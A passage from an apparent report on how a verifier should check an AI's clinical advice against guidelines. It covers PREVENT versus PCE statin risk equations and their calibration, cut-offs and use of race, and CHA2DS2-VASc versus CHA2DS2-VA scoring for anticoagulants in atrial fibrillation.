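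Using a single value of *k* is a simplification, because the error differs between groups. *Cardiovascular risk perception in women* (2015) cites results from the Multi-Ethnic Study of Atherosclerosis (MESA), which enrolled Americans without heart disease between 2000 and 2002. Four risk scores, including the PCE, overstated risk by 8% to 67% in women and by 37% to 154% in men. A predicted risk of 7.5%, the cut-off, would correspond to a true risk of 6.9% for a woman if the score overstated her risk by 8%, and 3.0% for a man if it overstated his by 154%.

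PREVENT generally does better. *External Validation of the American Heart Association PREVENT Cardiovascular Disease Risk Equations* (Scheuermann, Brown and colleagues, 2024) tested both sets of equations against deaths over ten years in a sample representing 172.9 million Americans. PREVENT was better at ranking people by risk and better calibrated.

It is less clear why the PCE overestimate risk. They come from older studies, and more people now take drugs that prevent heart attacks. However, *Prediction of atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease mortality in a nationally representative cohort* (2017) notes that greater use of statins, more operations to reopen arteries and better counting of events could not fully explain the excess. The share that statins do explain matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to start one.

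### Treated and untreated risk

How much a statin helps depends on the patient's risk without it. The guideline assumes that a moderate-intensity statin prevents 35% of heart attacks and strokes. If so, it would lower a man's ten-year risk from 6% to 3.9%, a reduction of 2.1 percentage points. To decide whether that reduction is worth the side effects, he and his doctor need to know his risk without a statin.

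The data used to build risk equations don't measure untreated risk directly, because many of the people studied start treatment during follow-up. Suppose researchers follow 1,000 people whose untreated risk is 6%. Without statins, 60 of them would have a heart attack or stroke. If half of them start a statin on the first day, only 49 or 50 will. An equation fitted to these people gives a risk of 4.95%, which is just under the class 1 cut-off. A new patient with the same untreated risk then misses the recommendation because so many people in the study took statins. PREVENT's statin input doesn't solve this, since it records only whether someone was taking the drug when follow-up began.

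Lee, Onwuzurike and colleagues (2025), in *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure*, used pharmacy records to examine this. They studied 193,885 members of Kaiser Permanente Southern California, a large health system, who were aged 40 to 75 in 2013 and had no ASCVD, no diabetes and no recent statin prescription. Over ten years, 6,528 of them had a heart attack or stroke or died of coronary disease, and 48.8% filled at least one statin prescription. The table shows the groups nearest the cut-offs.

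| Equation and predicted risk | Average prediction | Events, everyone | Events, no statin | Events, statin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PREVENT, 5% to below 7.5% | 6.1% | 5.2% | 9.2% | 3.8% |
| PREVENT, 7.5% to below 10% | 8.6% | 8.1% | 13.5% | 6.1% |
| PCE, 5% to below 7.5% | 6.2% | 3.6% | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| PCE, 7.5% to below 10% | 8.7% | 4.5% | 8.3% | 3.0% |

(For the 9.2%, the published table has 8.2%, but with a confidence interval of 8.6% to 9.9%. The event counts imply about 9.2%.)

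Among all patients, PREVENT's predictions were close to the observed risk, while the PCE predicted nearly twice the observed risk. But PREVENT greatly underestimated risk among people who never took a statin, for whom the PCE were about right. The two ranked people by risk about equally well, with C-statistics of 0.723 for PREVENT and 0.725 for the PCE. Lee and colleagues conclude that doctors who rely on PREVENT alone when deciding whether to start a statin may treat too few people.

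The comparison probably exaggerates the problem. In the PREVENT rows, people who took a statin had 55% to 59% fewer events than people who didn't. That is much more than a moderate-intensity statin achieves, and only 11.3% of the people who filled a prescription had the drug for more than 80% of the follow-up, so something else must separate the groups. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that treatment was not randomized, so the people who started a statin may have differed in other ways. They also counted a patient as untreated if he had filled no statin prescription by the end of his follow-up, which ended at his first event. A man who had a heart attack in the second year had little time to start a statin, so early events accumulate in the untreated group.

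A rough calculation avoids this by analysing everyone together. The event counts imply that about three quarters of the people in each PREVENT row took a statin at some point. Suppose that they all took it for the full ten years, that it prevented 35% of their events, and that their underlying risk was the same as everyone else's. Untreated risk in the two PREVENT rows would then be about 7.0% and 10.9%, compared with predictions of 6.1% and 8.6%. The same calculation for the PCE rows gives 4.6% and 6.0%, compared with predictions of 6.2% and 8.7%. Most people took the drug for much less than ten years, so the true figures are probably lower.

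By this estimate, the PCE overstate even untreated risk by at least a third, while PREVENT understates it by at most about a fifth in these groups. Someone with a PREVENT score of 4.5% may therefore have an untreated risk slightly above 5%, and would then get a weaker recommendation from the guideline than if PREVENT estimated untreated risk.

The choice of PREVENT version adds to the doubt. In this cohort, the full version, which includes the optional inputs the guideline prefers, gave lower estimates than the base version and so understated untreated risk by more.

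### What happened to people who lost the recommendation

Murphy, Hershey and colleagues (2026) tested the new equation and cut-offs together in *Impact of the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline on ASCVD Reclassification and Statin Recommendations*. They applied the old and new rules to baseline measurements from 6,098 MESA participants and looked at who had a heart attack or stroke over a median of ten years. 366 people (6.0%) did.

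The PCE overstated risk in every category, as observed events were only 50% to 64% of the number expected. For PREVENT, they were 81% to 115%. At the class 1 cut-offs, the share of participants recommended a statin fell from 55.2% to 50.4%. Both shares are based only on the ten-year score, so they include people with diabetes, many of whom would qualify for a statin without a score.

The net change combines 506 people who lost the recommendation with 215 who gained it. Of those who lost it, 25 (4.9%) had an event. The study's table of reclassified participants shows 12 events (5.6%) among those who gained it. The new rule therefore moved the recommendation towards people at slightly higher risk, though with so few events the difference could be due to chance. It also dropped a group whose event rate was almost exactly the 5% at which the class 1 recommendation begins. Of the 506, 452 moved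 to the borderline category, where a statin is still considered reasonable under the guideline.

Two features of the study may make PREVENT look better than it is. Researchers used MESA data to develop the equations, so the study is not an independent test. Statin use also rose during follow-up, and some of the people who lost the recommendation may have avoided a heart attack because they were taking the drug. Their untreated risk could have been above 5%.

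Murphy and colleagues used the full version of PREVENT for their main analysis. With the base version, the share of people recommended a statin fell only to 54.0%, so most of the reduction in the main analysis came from the optional inputs.

Even a well-calibrated score is right only on average. Among people with a PREVENT risk below 3%, the event rate was 0.9% for those with no calcium in their coronary arteries and 7.0% for those with a calcium score of 100 or more. A verifier can confirm that a patient's score is 2.5% and that the equation is accurate for people with that score, but the patient may still belong to a group with more than twice that risk. The guideline's calcium scan can find such people, but a patient with a low score may never be offered one.

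### One cut-off, different patients

No single new cut-off can reproduce the old pattern of treatment, because the two equations differ more for some people than for others. *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility by Subgroup* (Wright, McCoy and colleagues, 2025) showed this with the records of 50,123 patients who visited Vanderbilt University's primary care clinics in 2023. Their average ten-year risk was 7.5% by the PCE and 3.6% by PREVENT. For the 36,430 patients who were not on a statin, the table compares the number eligible under PREVENT with the number eligible at a PCE risk of 7.5%.

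| Patients | PREVENT, 7.5% cut-off | PREVENT, 3% cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| All | 78.2% fewer | 27.5% more |
| Women | 82.6% fewer | 53.7% more |
| Aged 40 to 49 | 97.8% fewer | 11.5% fewer |
| Black patients | 81.2% fewer | 4.7% fewer |

At the 3% cut-off, eligibility rose by 32.7% among White patients, so lowering the cut-off restored total eligibility but widened the gap between groups. The study predates the guideline and doesn't match it exactly, because the guideline gives only a class 2a recommendation at a PREVENT risk of 3% and the study's comparison leaves out the thirty-year estimate.

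Wright and colleagues describe a disagreement about how to respond to the lower scores. Some doctors wanted to keep the 7.5% cut-off. They argued that the PCE had led to overtreatment, that statins can cause muscle symptoms and diabetes, and that about 78 people must take a statin to prevent one cardiovascular event. Others wanted a cut-off as low as 3%, because trials show a net benefit at that level of risk. The guideline panel mostly agreed with the second group. Neither argument depends on how PREVENT affects any particular group of patients, so its uneven effects were easy to miss.

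The PCE overestimate cardiovascular risk for most Americans, but earlier research found that they underestimated it for people with HIV, whose risk is 1.5 to 2 times that of other people. *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Among People with HIV Using the PREVENT Equations* (Durstenfeld, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2025) compared the PCE with PREVENT in 2,853 patients in San Francisco. The median predicted risk was 7.7% by the PCE and 3.3% by PREVENT. A federal HIV guideline strongly recommended a statin for people with HIV whose risk was 5% or more. That included 67.3% of the patients in the study by the PCE, but only 28.6% by PREVENT.

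Durstenfeld and colleagues had no data on later heart attacks, so they could not test either equation's calibration. But if the PCE already underestimate risk for people with HIV, an equation that gives less than half the PCE's estimate is very likely worse. The 2026 guideline recommends statins for most such patients without using a score, so a verifier needs to mention the error only if the AI used the score to choose the dose.

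### Race as an input

The American Heart Association left race out of PREVENT because of a growing consensus that the link between race and heart disease is social. Sadiya Khan, who chaired the group that wrote the association's statement, said that race had stood in for the experience of racism and its effects on health, according to *American Heart Association removes race from heart disease risk calculator* in Becker's Hospital Review. Critics of including race in risk equations worried that readers would take it as evidence of a biological difference. PREVENT instead offers a neighbourhood deprivation index as an optional input.

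Medicine had already made a similar change to the formula for kidney function. Mensah (2026), in *Race-Free Equations and Cardiovascular Risk Assessment*, explains that the older kidney formulas included a race term that artificially raised the results of people of African descent. A higher result suggests healthier kidneys, so the term could hide disease. Removing it should make some Black patients eligible for treatment sooner.

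With the statin rule, removing race seems to have had the opposite effect. At class 1, recommendations fell almost three times as far among Black adults as among White adults. When Diao and colleagues added the class 2 recommendations, Black adults gained 6.2 points and White adults gained 12.5. In MESA, the share of Black participants with a recommendation fell from 65.2% to 55.1%, while the share of Hispanic participants fell by only one point. On average, the older equations assigned Black adults more risk, although they give some Black patients, such as the man of 60, a lower score than a White patient with the same values.

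The main defence of PREVENT is that it is accurate. In *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*, a study of 361,778 primary care patients, Yan, Bacong and colleagues (2025) found that PREVENT predicted ASCVD better than the PCE overall and within racial and ethnic groups. Among Black participants in MESA, Murphy and colleagues found that the number of observed events was 94% to 111% of the number PREVENT predicted. If those results hold, Black adults lost more statin recommendations because the PCE had overstated their risk by more.

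That defence has limits. MESA included no one under 45, and Murphy and colleagues cite other research in which PREVENT underestimated risk in young Black adults. Wright and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation, also in MESA, in which PREVENT underestimated risk in White, Black and Hispanic participants. All these studies compare predictions with events in people who could start a statin during follow-up, so good calibration doesn't establish that the equation correctly predicts untreated risk in any group.

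*Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* (2026) argues for keeping race in a model. In that cohort, 35.9% of Black patients had a cardiovascular event within three years, compared with 20.7% of White patients. Without the race term, the model would understate a typical Black patient's risk by about 3 percentage points. These patients were at very high risk, so the result is weak evidence of the size of the effect in ordinary primary care. Even in this cohort, the race term accounts for only a small part of the 15-point gap, and the model's other inputs must account for much of the rest.

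The same paper objects that a neighbourhood average may be wrong for an individual who lives there. Durstenfeld and colleagues point out that a patient can gain or lose a statin recommendation just by moving house. In the Vanderbilt clinics, the deprivation index narrowed the gap between Black patients and others, but did so by lowering the scores of patients who weren't Black.

Some risk equations used outside the United States account for ethnicity. *Race and Ethnicity in Cardiovascular Disease Risk Prediction for Multiethnic Populations* (2026) reports that the European SCORE2 model applies multipliers for different ethnic groups and that Singapore's version of the Framingham score keeps ethnicity as an input. Broad ethnic categories can hide differences between the groups within them. *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander* (2026), which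 covers 542,848 adults, reports that the equations were well calibrated overall but performed unevenly across Asian ethnic groups.

Better data could show whether PREVENT is accurate for Black adults of each age, but not whether one cut-off is fair to a group that already has worse outcomes and less treatment. Diao and colleagues suggest using risk enhancers and calcium scans, which the guideline already allows, to find Black patients whose scores are too low. A verifier can check whether an AI considered those steps. It should not try to correct the score by returning to the PCE for Black patients and applying the 2026 cut-offs, because that combines two rules and overstates risk in most of the people it is meant to help.

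### Three policies for a verifier

When an equation may be miscalibrated, a verifier can apply the guideline as written, correct the equation with local data, or report the guideline's answer and note the possible miscalibration.

If verifiers apply the guideline as written, any two with the same inputs and the same version of PREVENT will agree, and the equation stays paired with the cut-off that the panel chose for it. For the man of 60, the verifier reports that PREVENT estimates his risk at 5.1% and that the guideline recommends at least a moderate-intensity statin. Both statements are true even if PREVENT is miscalibrated. The weakness is that a reader may take them as confirmation that his actual risk is 5.1%, and for some patients the equation could be far off. Among Chinese participants in MESA, observed events were as low as 21% of the number expected in one risk category, although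 the whole group had only 25 events, too few for a firm estimate.

Local recalibration addresses the miscalibration directly. *Validation and Recalibration of PCE, China-PAR, and PREVENT Models* (2026) describes adjusting three sets of equations to people in Kailuan, China, and testing the adjusted equations on 31,557 others. After one type of adjustment, the PCE predicted almost the right number of events in men, but the estimates were still too extreme, with a calibration slope of 0.66 (1 is ideal). A second type brought the slope to 1.0. The C-statistic was 0.677 both times.

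Recalibrating an equation takes thousands of local patients with years of follow-up, so it is a job for a health system rather than a verifier with one patient's record. It can also move the estimate in the wrong direction. In the Californian cohort, 5.2% of people with a PREVENT risk of 5% to 7.5% had events, compared with a predicted 6.1%. A hospital that scaled PREVENT to match would reduce the man's risk from 5.1% to 4.3%, below the class 1 cut-off. If it used only the patients who never took a statin, his risk would rise to 7.7%. The first correction includes the effect of other people's treatment in his risk, and the second relies on a group in which early events are overrepresented.

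Correcting the scores doesn't by itself determine who should be treated, because the clinic also has to choose a cut-off. Suppose a clinic still uses the PCE, finds that the equations overstate risk by 80%, and divides every score by 1.8. The man's 10.5% becomes 5.8%. If the clinic keeps the old cut-off of 7.5%, it no longer recommends a statin for him, and the true risk at which it recommends statins rises from 4.2% to 7.5%. If it divides the cut-off by 1.8 as well, every patient gets the same advice as before.

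Whether to keep the 7.5% cut-off depends on why its authors chose it. If they calculated that benefits exceed harms at a true risk of 7.5%, the clinic was treating too many people and should keep the cut-off. If they chose it knowing that the equation overestimated risk, the cut-off has to come down with the scores. Wright and colleagues cite an estimate that using PREVENT with the old cut-offs for both statins and blood pressure drugs would lead to 107,000 more heart attacks in the United States over ten years. The 2026 panel based its 3% cut-off on a comparison of benefit and harm, so a clinic that corrects PREVENT locally could reasonably keep that cut-off, but only if the corrected score estimates untreated risk.

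The remaining policy is to report separately whether the recommendation agrees with the guideline and whether the risk estimate is in doubt. For the man of 60, a verifier could write that PREVENT gives 5.1%, that the guideline recommends a statin at that level, and that his untreated risk may be somewhat higher, which would not change the recommendation. The same evidence matters more for a man at 4.6%, for whom the guideline considers a statin reasonable, because his untreated risk could be above 5%, where the guideline would recommend one. His doctor may want to consider risk enhancers or a calcium scan before deciding.

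This policy can also fail if the warning is too vague. "Risk scores may be inaccurate" applies to every patient, and doctors will soon ignore it. The verifier also has to decide which of the conflicting calibration studies to believe. A useful warning should include the likely direction and size of the error, the people in whom researchers found it, and whether it could move the patient across a cut-off. The warning should not change the verdict on whether the AI followed the guideline.

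With those limits, separate reporting is the best of the three options for a verifier. Recalibration is better left to health systems and guideline panels, which can review the cut-off at the same time.

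## Anticoagulants in atrial fibrillation: CHA2DS2-VASc and CHA2DS2-VA

In atrial fibrillation, the upper chambers of the heart quiver instead of beating regularly. Blood can pool and clot there, and a clot that travels to the brain causes a stroke. Untreated atrial fibrillation makes such a stroke about five times as likely, according to the *2024 ESC Guidelines for the management of atrial fibrillation* (Van Gelder, Rienstra and colleagues, 2024), the current guideline of the European Society of Cardiology. Anticoagulants are drugs that slow clotting. Warfarin, the traditional anticoagulant, reduces the risk of stroke by 64%. The newer direct oral anticoagulants (DOACs), such as apixaban and rivaroxaban, work at least as well and cause about half as many bleeds inside the skull. But any anticoagulant can cause serious bleeding, a risk that doctors assess separately, so guidelines recommend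 these drugs only for people whose risk of stroke is high enough.

Doctors estimate stroke risk with a points score that takes seconds to add up. It is harder to decide which conditions the patient has and to match the total to the right guideline.

### The points and their definitions

CHA2DS2-VASc dates from 2010. Each letter stands for a risk factor, and a 2 marks the risk factors that earn two points. CHA2DS2-VA is the same score without the point for female sex, so its maximum is 8 instead of 9. The 2023 US guideline, which the American Heart Association issued with three other societies, reprints the 2010 definitions, while the European guideline has its own definitions.

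| Item | Points | 2024 European definition | 2010 definition in the US guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| C: heart failure | 1 | Symptoms and signs at any ejection fraction, or an ejection fraction of 40% or less without symptoms | Symptoms and signs, confirmed by objective evidence of cardiac dysfunction |
| H: hypertension | 1 | Resting pressure above 140/90 at least twice, or current drug treatment | Resting pressure above 140 systolic or 90 diastolic at least twice, or current drug treatment |
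| A2: age | 2 | 75 or over | 75 or over |
| D: diabetes | 1 | Type 1 or type 2 by current criteria, or glucose-lowering treatment | Fasting glucose of 126 mg/dL or more, or glucose-lowering treatment |
| S2: stroke or clot | 2 | Stroke, transient ischaemic attack (a brief blockage) or a clot that lodged in an artery | Ischaemic stroke, transient ischaemic attack, peripheral embolism or pulmonary embolism |
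| V: vascular disease | 1 | Heart attack, angina, a procedure to reopen arteries, or significant coronary disease on imaging; leg pain from narrowed arteries, a procedure on the abdominal aorta, or complex plaque in the aorta | Heart attack, angina or a coronary procedure; leg pain from narrowed arteries, surgery on the aorta or leg vessels, or arterial and venous thrombosis |
| A: age | 1 | 65 to 74 | 65 to 74 |
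| Sc: sex | 1 | Not counted (CHA2DS2-VA) | Female |

The ejection fraction in the first row is the share of blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat. A man who feels well but has an ejection fraction of 38% gets the heart failure point under the European definition but not under the 2010 one, although a footnote elsewhere in the US guideline also counts "left ventricular dysfunction". A woman with breathlessness and swollen ankles who is still waiting for a scan can get the point under the European definition, because symptoms and signs are enough, but the 2010 definition requires a measurement. Lung disease can also cause breathlessness, so a clinician has to decide whether her symptoms are due to heart failure.

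European cardiologists abolished the "mildly reduced" ejection fraction category of heart failure in August 2026, according to HCPLive's *ESC Congress 2026* (2026). An old note may contain this label, but the patient still scores the point for heart failure, because symptomatic heart failure counts at any ejection fraction.

Hypertension counts even when treatment controls it. A man whose blood pressure is 124/76 on amlodipine gets the point, and an AI that looks only at recent readings will miss it. A single high reading in someone who takes no medication is not enough for the point.

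Searching the medication list can cause the opposite error. Many people with atrial fibrillation take a beta-blocker to slow the heart, and some take dapagliflozin, originally a diabetes drug, for heart failure. A program that infers diagnoses from drug names could give a patient on both drugs points for hypertension and diabetes when he has neither. The European definition of diabetes can be met by "treatment with glucose lowering therapy", so a literal reading would seem to allow the diabetes point.

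Under the European definition of vascular disease, coronary disease on a scan counts only if it is "significant", so a radiologist's remark about mild calcification isn't enough to tell whether a patient meets the definition. Plaque in the aorta counts only if it is mobile, ulcerated, on a stalk or at least 4 mm thick.

The definitions differ most on clots in veins. A pulmonary embolism, a clot that travels from a vein to the lungs, adds two points under the 2010 definitions and none under the European ones, which count only arterial clots. A man of 60 with atrial fibrillation and an old pulmonary embolism therefore scores 2 or 0, though he may need an anticoagulant for the embolism itself, whatever his score. If an AI reports only his total, a verifier can't tell which definition it used.

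### The European and US rules

The European guideline bases its advice on the CHA2DS2-VA score, while the US guideline uses the estimated yearly risk of stroke or another clot and gives the corresponding CHA2DS2-VASc values.

| Guideline | Weaker recommendation | Stronger recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| European, 2024 | Score of 1: should be considered (class IIa) | Score of 2 or more: recommended (class I) |
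| US, 2023 | Yearly risk of 1% to below 2%, or a score of 1 in men and 2 in women: reasonable (class 2a) | Yearly risk of 2% or more, for example a score of 2 or more in men and 3 or more in women: recommended (class 1) |

Both guidelines still appear to be current. The American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* (2026) summarises new quality-of-care measures based on the 2023 guideline. epocrates' *ESC Congress 2026* (September 2026), a synopsis from a medical reference service, still describes both guidelines as advising doctors to consider treatment at the intermediate level.

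To see where the rules differ, compare a man and a woman with the same conditions.

| Age and conditions | CHA2DS2-VA, either sex | CHA2DS2-VASc, man | CHA2DS2-VASc, woman | Advice under both guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, none | 0 | 0 | 1 | No anticoagulant |
| 60, hypertension | 1 | 1 | 2 | Consider one (class 2a) |
| 60, hypertension and diabetes | 2 | 2 | 3 | Recommended (class 1) |
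| 76, hypertension and diabetes | 4 | 4 | 5 | Recommended (class 1) |

The woman's CHA2DS2-VASc score is always one point higher than the man's, but the US cut-offs for women are also one point higher, so the extra point cancels out and the two rules differ only in notation in these cases. Van Gelder and colleagues say the same of earlier guidelines, which in their view had "effectively" used CHA2DS2-VA already.

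The advice does change if an AI combines the score from one guideline with the cut-off from the other. If it applies the European cut-offs to CHA2DS2-VASc, the woman with hypertension scores 2 and gets a class I recommendation instead of class IIa. The woman with no conditions scores 1, and the AI suggests considering an anticoagulant, which neither guideline advises for her. If it applies the US cut-offs for women to CHA2DS2-VA, the woman with hypertension and diabetes drops from class 1 to class 2a. Neither mistake affects men, so testing the AI only on male patients would not reveal them.

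Other guidelines treat the sexes differently or set other cut-offs. *CHA2DS2-VA instead of CHA2DS2-VASc for stroke risk stratification* (Boriani, Vitolo and Mei, 2024) lists eleven issued since 2018. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) set a CHA2DS2-VASc cut-off of 2 in 2021 without raising it for women. A 58-year-old woman with hypertension alone reaches that cut-off, while for a man with the same history NICE says only that treatment should be considered. The 2018 Australian and 2020 Canadian guidelines make a strong recommendation for both. The US recommendation for such patients changed from class 2b in 2019 to class 2a in 2023.

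The US rule depends on yearly risk, so the choice of score can also change the advice within that guideline. CHA2DS2-VASc is the guideline's preferred score, but other validated scores are accepted, including ATRIA and GARFIELD-AF. According to epocrates, the 2026 quality measures also accept them. A man of 70 with hypertension scores 2 on CHA2DS2-VASc, which corresponds to a class 1 recommendation. His ATRIA score is 4 (3 for age and 1 for hypertension), which the guideline's table classes as low risk, with 0.64 events per 100 people per year in the study that produced the score. His risk is also low on GARFIELD-AF.

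### Patients outside the scope of the score

Some patients need an anticoagulant whatever their score. The European guideline gives a class I recommendation to treat everyone who has atrial fibrillation with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy (a thickened heart muscle) or cardiac amyloidosis (protein deposits in the heart). An AI that withholds treatment from such a patient because of a score of 0 is giving the wrong advice, even if it calculated the score correctly. MDCalc also limits CHA2DS2-VA to people without a mechanical heart valve or moderate to severe mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve). Patients with either should take warfarin instead of a DOAC.

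How the atrial fibrillation was found also matters. Pacemakers can record short episodes the patient never notices. In two trials of people with such episodes, clots occurred at about 1% a year, which Van Gelder and colleagues say is lower than they would expect in ordinary atrial fibrillation with a CHA2DS2-VASc score of 4. For these patients, the guideline says only that a DOAC "may be considered" (class IIb) if their stroke risk is high and their bleeding risk is not. A verifier who sees a score of 4 should therefore check whether the diagnosis came from an electrocardiogram or only from a device.

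### New evidence at a score of 1

Until 2026 nobody had run a randomised trial of DOACs in people at intermediate risk, so both guidelines made only a moderate recommendation for them. The SINGLE-AF trial, presented in August 2026, enrolled people with one risk factor other than sex (a CHA2DS2-VA score of 1). According to the American College of Cardiology's *SINGLE-AF* (2026), researchers in South Korea randomly assigned 1,803 patients to a DOAC or to no anticoagulant. Their average age was 60, and nearly 24% were women.

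Within two years, 0.5% of those on a DOAC and 1.5% of the others had a stroke, a clot elsewhere in the body or a major bleed, or died of cardiovascular causes. HCPLive (2026) reports that most of the difference came from ischaemic stroke (0.1% with a DOAC and 1.1% without) and that major bleeding was no more common with treatment. If those figures hold, about 100 people have to take the drug for two years to prevent one stroke.

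If the two groups were about the same size, the main result is based on roughly 5 people in one and 14 in the other. The hazard ratio's confidence interval is wide (0.10 to 0.94), so the true benefit could be much smaller than the reported 69% reduction. touchCARDIO, a cardiology news site, reports the caution that far fewer events occurred than the researchers expected and that many untreated patients took antiplatelet drugs such as aspirin, which may have affected the comparison.

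A stroke rate of 1.1% over two years is a little over 0.5% a year, about half the lower limit of the US class 2a band. So the trial supports treating people with a score of 1, but in Korean patients whose measured risk was too low to qualify under the US percentages.

The European Society of Cardiology (2026) says the results should inform future guidelines. Until it revises its own, an AI that says an anticoagulant "is recommended" at a score of 1 overstates the guideline, although the trial is a reasonable argument for that advice. A verifier should report both facts rather than mark the advice as correct because of the trial or as dangerous because the guideline's recommendation is only moderate.

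### The dispute over the sex point

Van Gelder and colleagues give several reasons for dropping the point for female sex. Female sex seems to modify the effect of age and other conditions more than it raises risk on its own. Being female adds little risk for a woman of 50 with no other risk factors, but it may add more for an older woman. The point also makes the score harder to explain, because doctors have to add it and then allow for it in the cut-off. It also doesn't account for people who are non-binary, transgender or taking sex hormones.

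Recent data on prediction mostly support leaving sex out of the score, as CHA2DS2-VA does. Boriani and colleagues discuss a British study of 195,719 patients in which the two scores ranked patients by risk about equally well, with C-statistics between 0.62 and 0.71. Among patients not taking an anticoagulant, women had more strokes than men only at a CHA2DS2-VA score of 2 or more, where they already qualified for treatment. In Finland, CHA2DS2-VASc predicted strokes better in 2007 and 2008, when women with atrial fibrillation had more strokes than men. By 2017 and 2018 that gap had narrowed, and CHA2DS2-VA was the slightly better predictor.

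Critics think the point for female sex was dropped too early. Potpara, Romiti and Sohns (2024), in *The 2024 European Society of Cardiology Guidelines for Diagnosis and Management*, argue that it probably drew doctors' attention to women's risk and so helped to narrow the treatment gap between women and men. If so, removing it could reopen the gap, particularly in countries with less equal care than Finland, Denmark or Britain. *Stroke prevention in atrial fibrillation*, a 2025 review, adds that women tend to fare worse after a stroke, and that the score omits some of their risk factors, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy.

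CHA2DS2-VA's validation also has gaps. MDCalc treats a British study by Champsi and colleagues as the source of the score, but that study excluded everyone aged 75 or over and everyone who had already had a stroke, which are the two items in the score worth two points each. Its combined outcome included death from any cause. Several members of the European guideline's task force, including both chairs, co-wrote the study. Other studies, including the Finnish one, tested the whole score.

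The 2024 European guideline grades the evidence for treating people at elevated risk at level A, but the evidence for using the CHA2DS2-VA cut-off to identify them at level C, essentially expert opinion. The evidence for the drugs is no weaker than in 2020, when the previous guideline gave level A to treatment at the equivalent CHA2DS2-VASc scores.

Studies that count women who fall below a treatment cut-off under the new score need careful reading. *Stroke Risk Stratification in Incident Atrial Fibrillation* covered 3,370 patients with an average age of 80. It classes the 3.2% of women with a CHA2DS2-VA score below 2 as being at very low risk, but under the European guideline a score of 1 is still a reason to consider treatment. *Clinical implications of the recalibrated CHA₂DS₂-VA score for women after ischemic stroke* found scores of 1 or less in 11 of 81 women and 1 of 80 men with atrial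 fibrillation who had just had a stroke. This is a reason for caution about low scores in women, but with the sex point those 11 women would have scored 2 or less, which is also below the US class 1 cut-off for women.

For deciding whether to treat, CHA2DS2-VA works as well as a rule that sets separate cut-offs for men and women, and it removes one way of making a mistake. Comparing how well the scores predict strokes can't show whether doctors will treat fewer women without the reminder.

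### The GLORIA-AF comparison

*Stroke risk stratifications according to CHA2DS2-VASc vs. CHA2DS2-VA* (Lam, Romiti and colleagues, 2025) is the most international of these comparisons. It used data from GLORIA-AF, a registry that enrolled adults around the world between 2014 and 2016, soon after a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, if their CHA2DS2-VASc score was at least 1. The analysis included 21,260 patients, 44.9% of them women. Lam and colleagues subtracted one point from each woman's score to get CHA2DS2-VA, then looked at who had a stroke, a transient ischaemic attack or another clot within a year.

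The table gives the area under the curve, a measure of ranking that is read like the C-statistic.

| Patients and outcome | CHA2DS2-VASc | CHA2DS2-VA |
|---|---|---|
| All, any clot or stroke | 0.632 | 0.637 |
| All, ischaemic stroke | 0.638 | 0.639 |
| No anticoagulant, any clot or stroke | 0.641 | 0.636 |
| No anticoagulant, ischaemic stroke | 0.660 | 0.646 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and both scores ranked people only modestly well. (The paper's abstract gives the figures for untreated patients without labelling them as such, so someone who checked an AI's summary against the abstract alone could attribute them to the whole group.)

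As with PREVENT, treatment complicates these results, because 82.4% of the patients took an anticoagulant, which prevents many of the strokes that the scores are meant to predict. After adjustment for the other items and for treatment, women in the whole group had about the same risk of stroke as men (hazard ratio 1.14, 95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.53). Among the 3,747 patients not on an anticoagulant, women's risk was 1.86 times as high as men's, with a confidence interval of 1.03 to 3.33.

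That is the best evidence in the study for keeping the sex point, since the score is meant to guide decisions about people not yet on treatment. But it is weak, because the interval only just excludes no difference, and doctors had chosen not to treat these patients for reasons that may have differed between men and women. The registry also left out men with a score of 0, so the study can't show how well either score identifies people who can safely go without treatment.

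Using these figures to choose between the guidelines has another problem. The area under the curve for CHA2DS2-VASc is calculated by ranking a woman with 3 points level with a man with 3, but the US guideline gives her the same advice as a man with 2. The US and European rules select the same people when the items are defined in the same way, so even a large difference between the two areas would not show that one rule selects patients better.

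### Why the same score can mean different risks

The yearly stroke risk for a given score depends on the group of patients studied. Across 15 studies cited in the US guideline, people with a CHA2DS2-VASc score of 2 had strokes at a rate of less than 1% a year in four studies, 1% to 2% in six and more than 2% in five. In every study, people with higher scores had more strokes, so the score still ranked patients in the right order.

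Some of the disagreement arises because certain studies count only strokes, while others also count clots elsewhere in the body. Van Gelder and colleagues add that definitions of the risk factors vary considerably between countries, so two hospitals could give the same patient different scores.

Patients with the same score can also have different stroke risks. A previous stroke gives a score of 2, as does having both hypertension and diabetes, but age and previous stroke are the strongest predictors. The score leaves out kidney disease, obesity and how much of the time the patient is in atrial fibrillation. It gives one point for hypertension whether or not treatment controls it, yet in one large trial a single raised blood pressure reading was associated with a 50% higher risk of stroke. Stroke rates in atrial fibrillation have also fallen over the past two decades, so older studies tend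 to give higher figures.

This matters most for the US rule, which contains both a percentage and a score. The guideline reprints rates from the ATRIA study, in which people with a CHA2DS2-VASc score of 2 had 0.83 events per 100 person-years. The rate was 1.66 at a score of 3 and did not pass 2 until a score of 4. By those figures, a man with a score of 2 would fall below even the class 2a band, although the guideline gives his score as an example of a risk of 2% or more. (The ATRIA rates combine men and women, so the rate for men alone may be different.)

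The percentages are not exact either. According to the US guideline, a simulation found that warfarin's benefits exceed its harms at stroke risks of 1.7% a year or more. The panel set its class 1 cut-off slightly higher, at 2%, and added the 1% level because DOACs cause less bleeding in the brain than warfarin. Van Gelder and colleagues put the treatment threshold implied by most risk scores at 0.6% to 1.0% a year, and say that population studies can't determine the right level for an individual.

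A fixed cut-off on the score is therefore easier to apply and check than a cut-off on risk, but it means patients in different places are treated at different levels of risk. The US guideline advises calibrating scores against local stroke rates, which, as with the statin equations, is a job for a health system. A verifier with one patient's record should check the score against the guideline's cut-off, and should not reject the advice because one study found a lower stroke rate at that score. If the AI also quotes a yearly risk, the verifier should check which study it came from and whether it covers strokes alone or all clots.

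### What an answer should state

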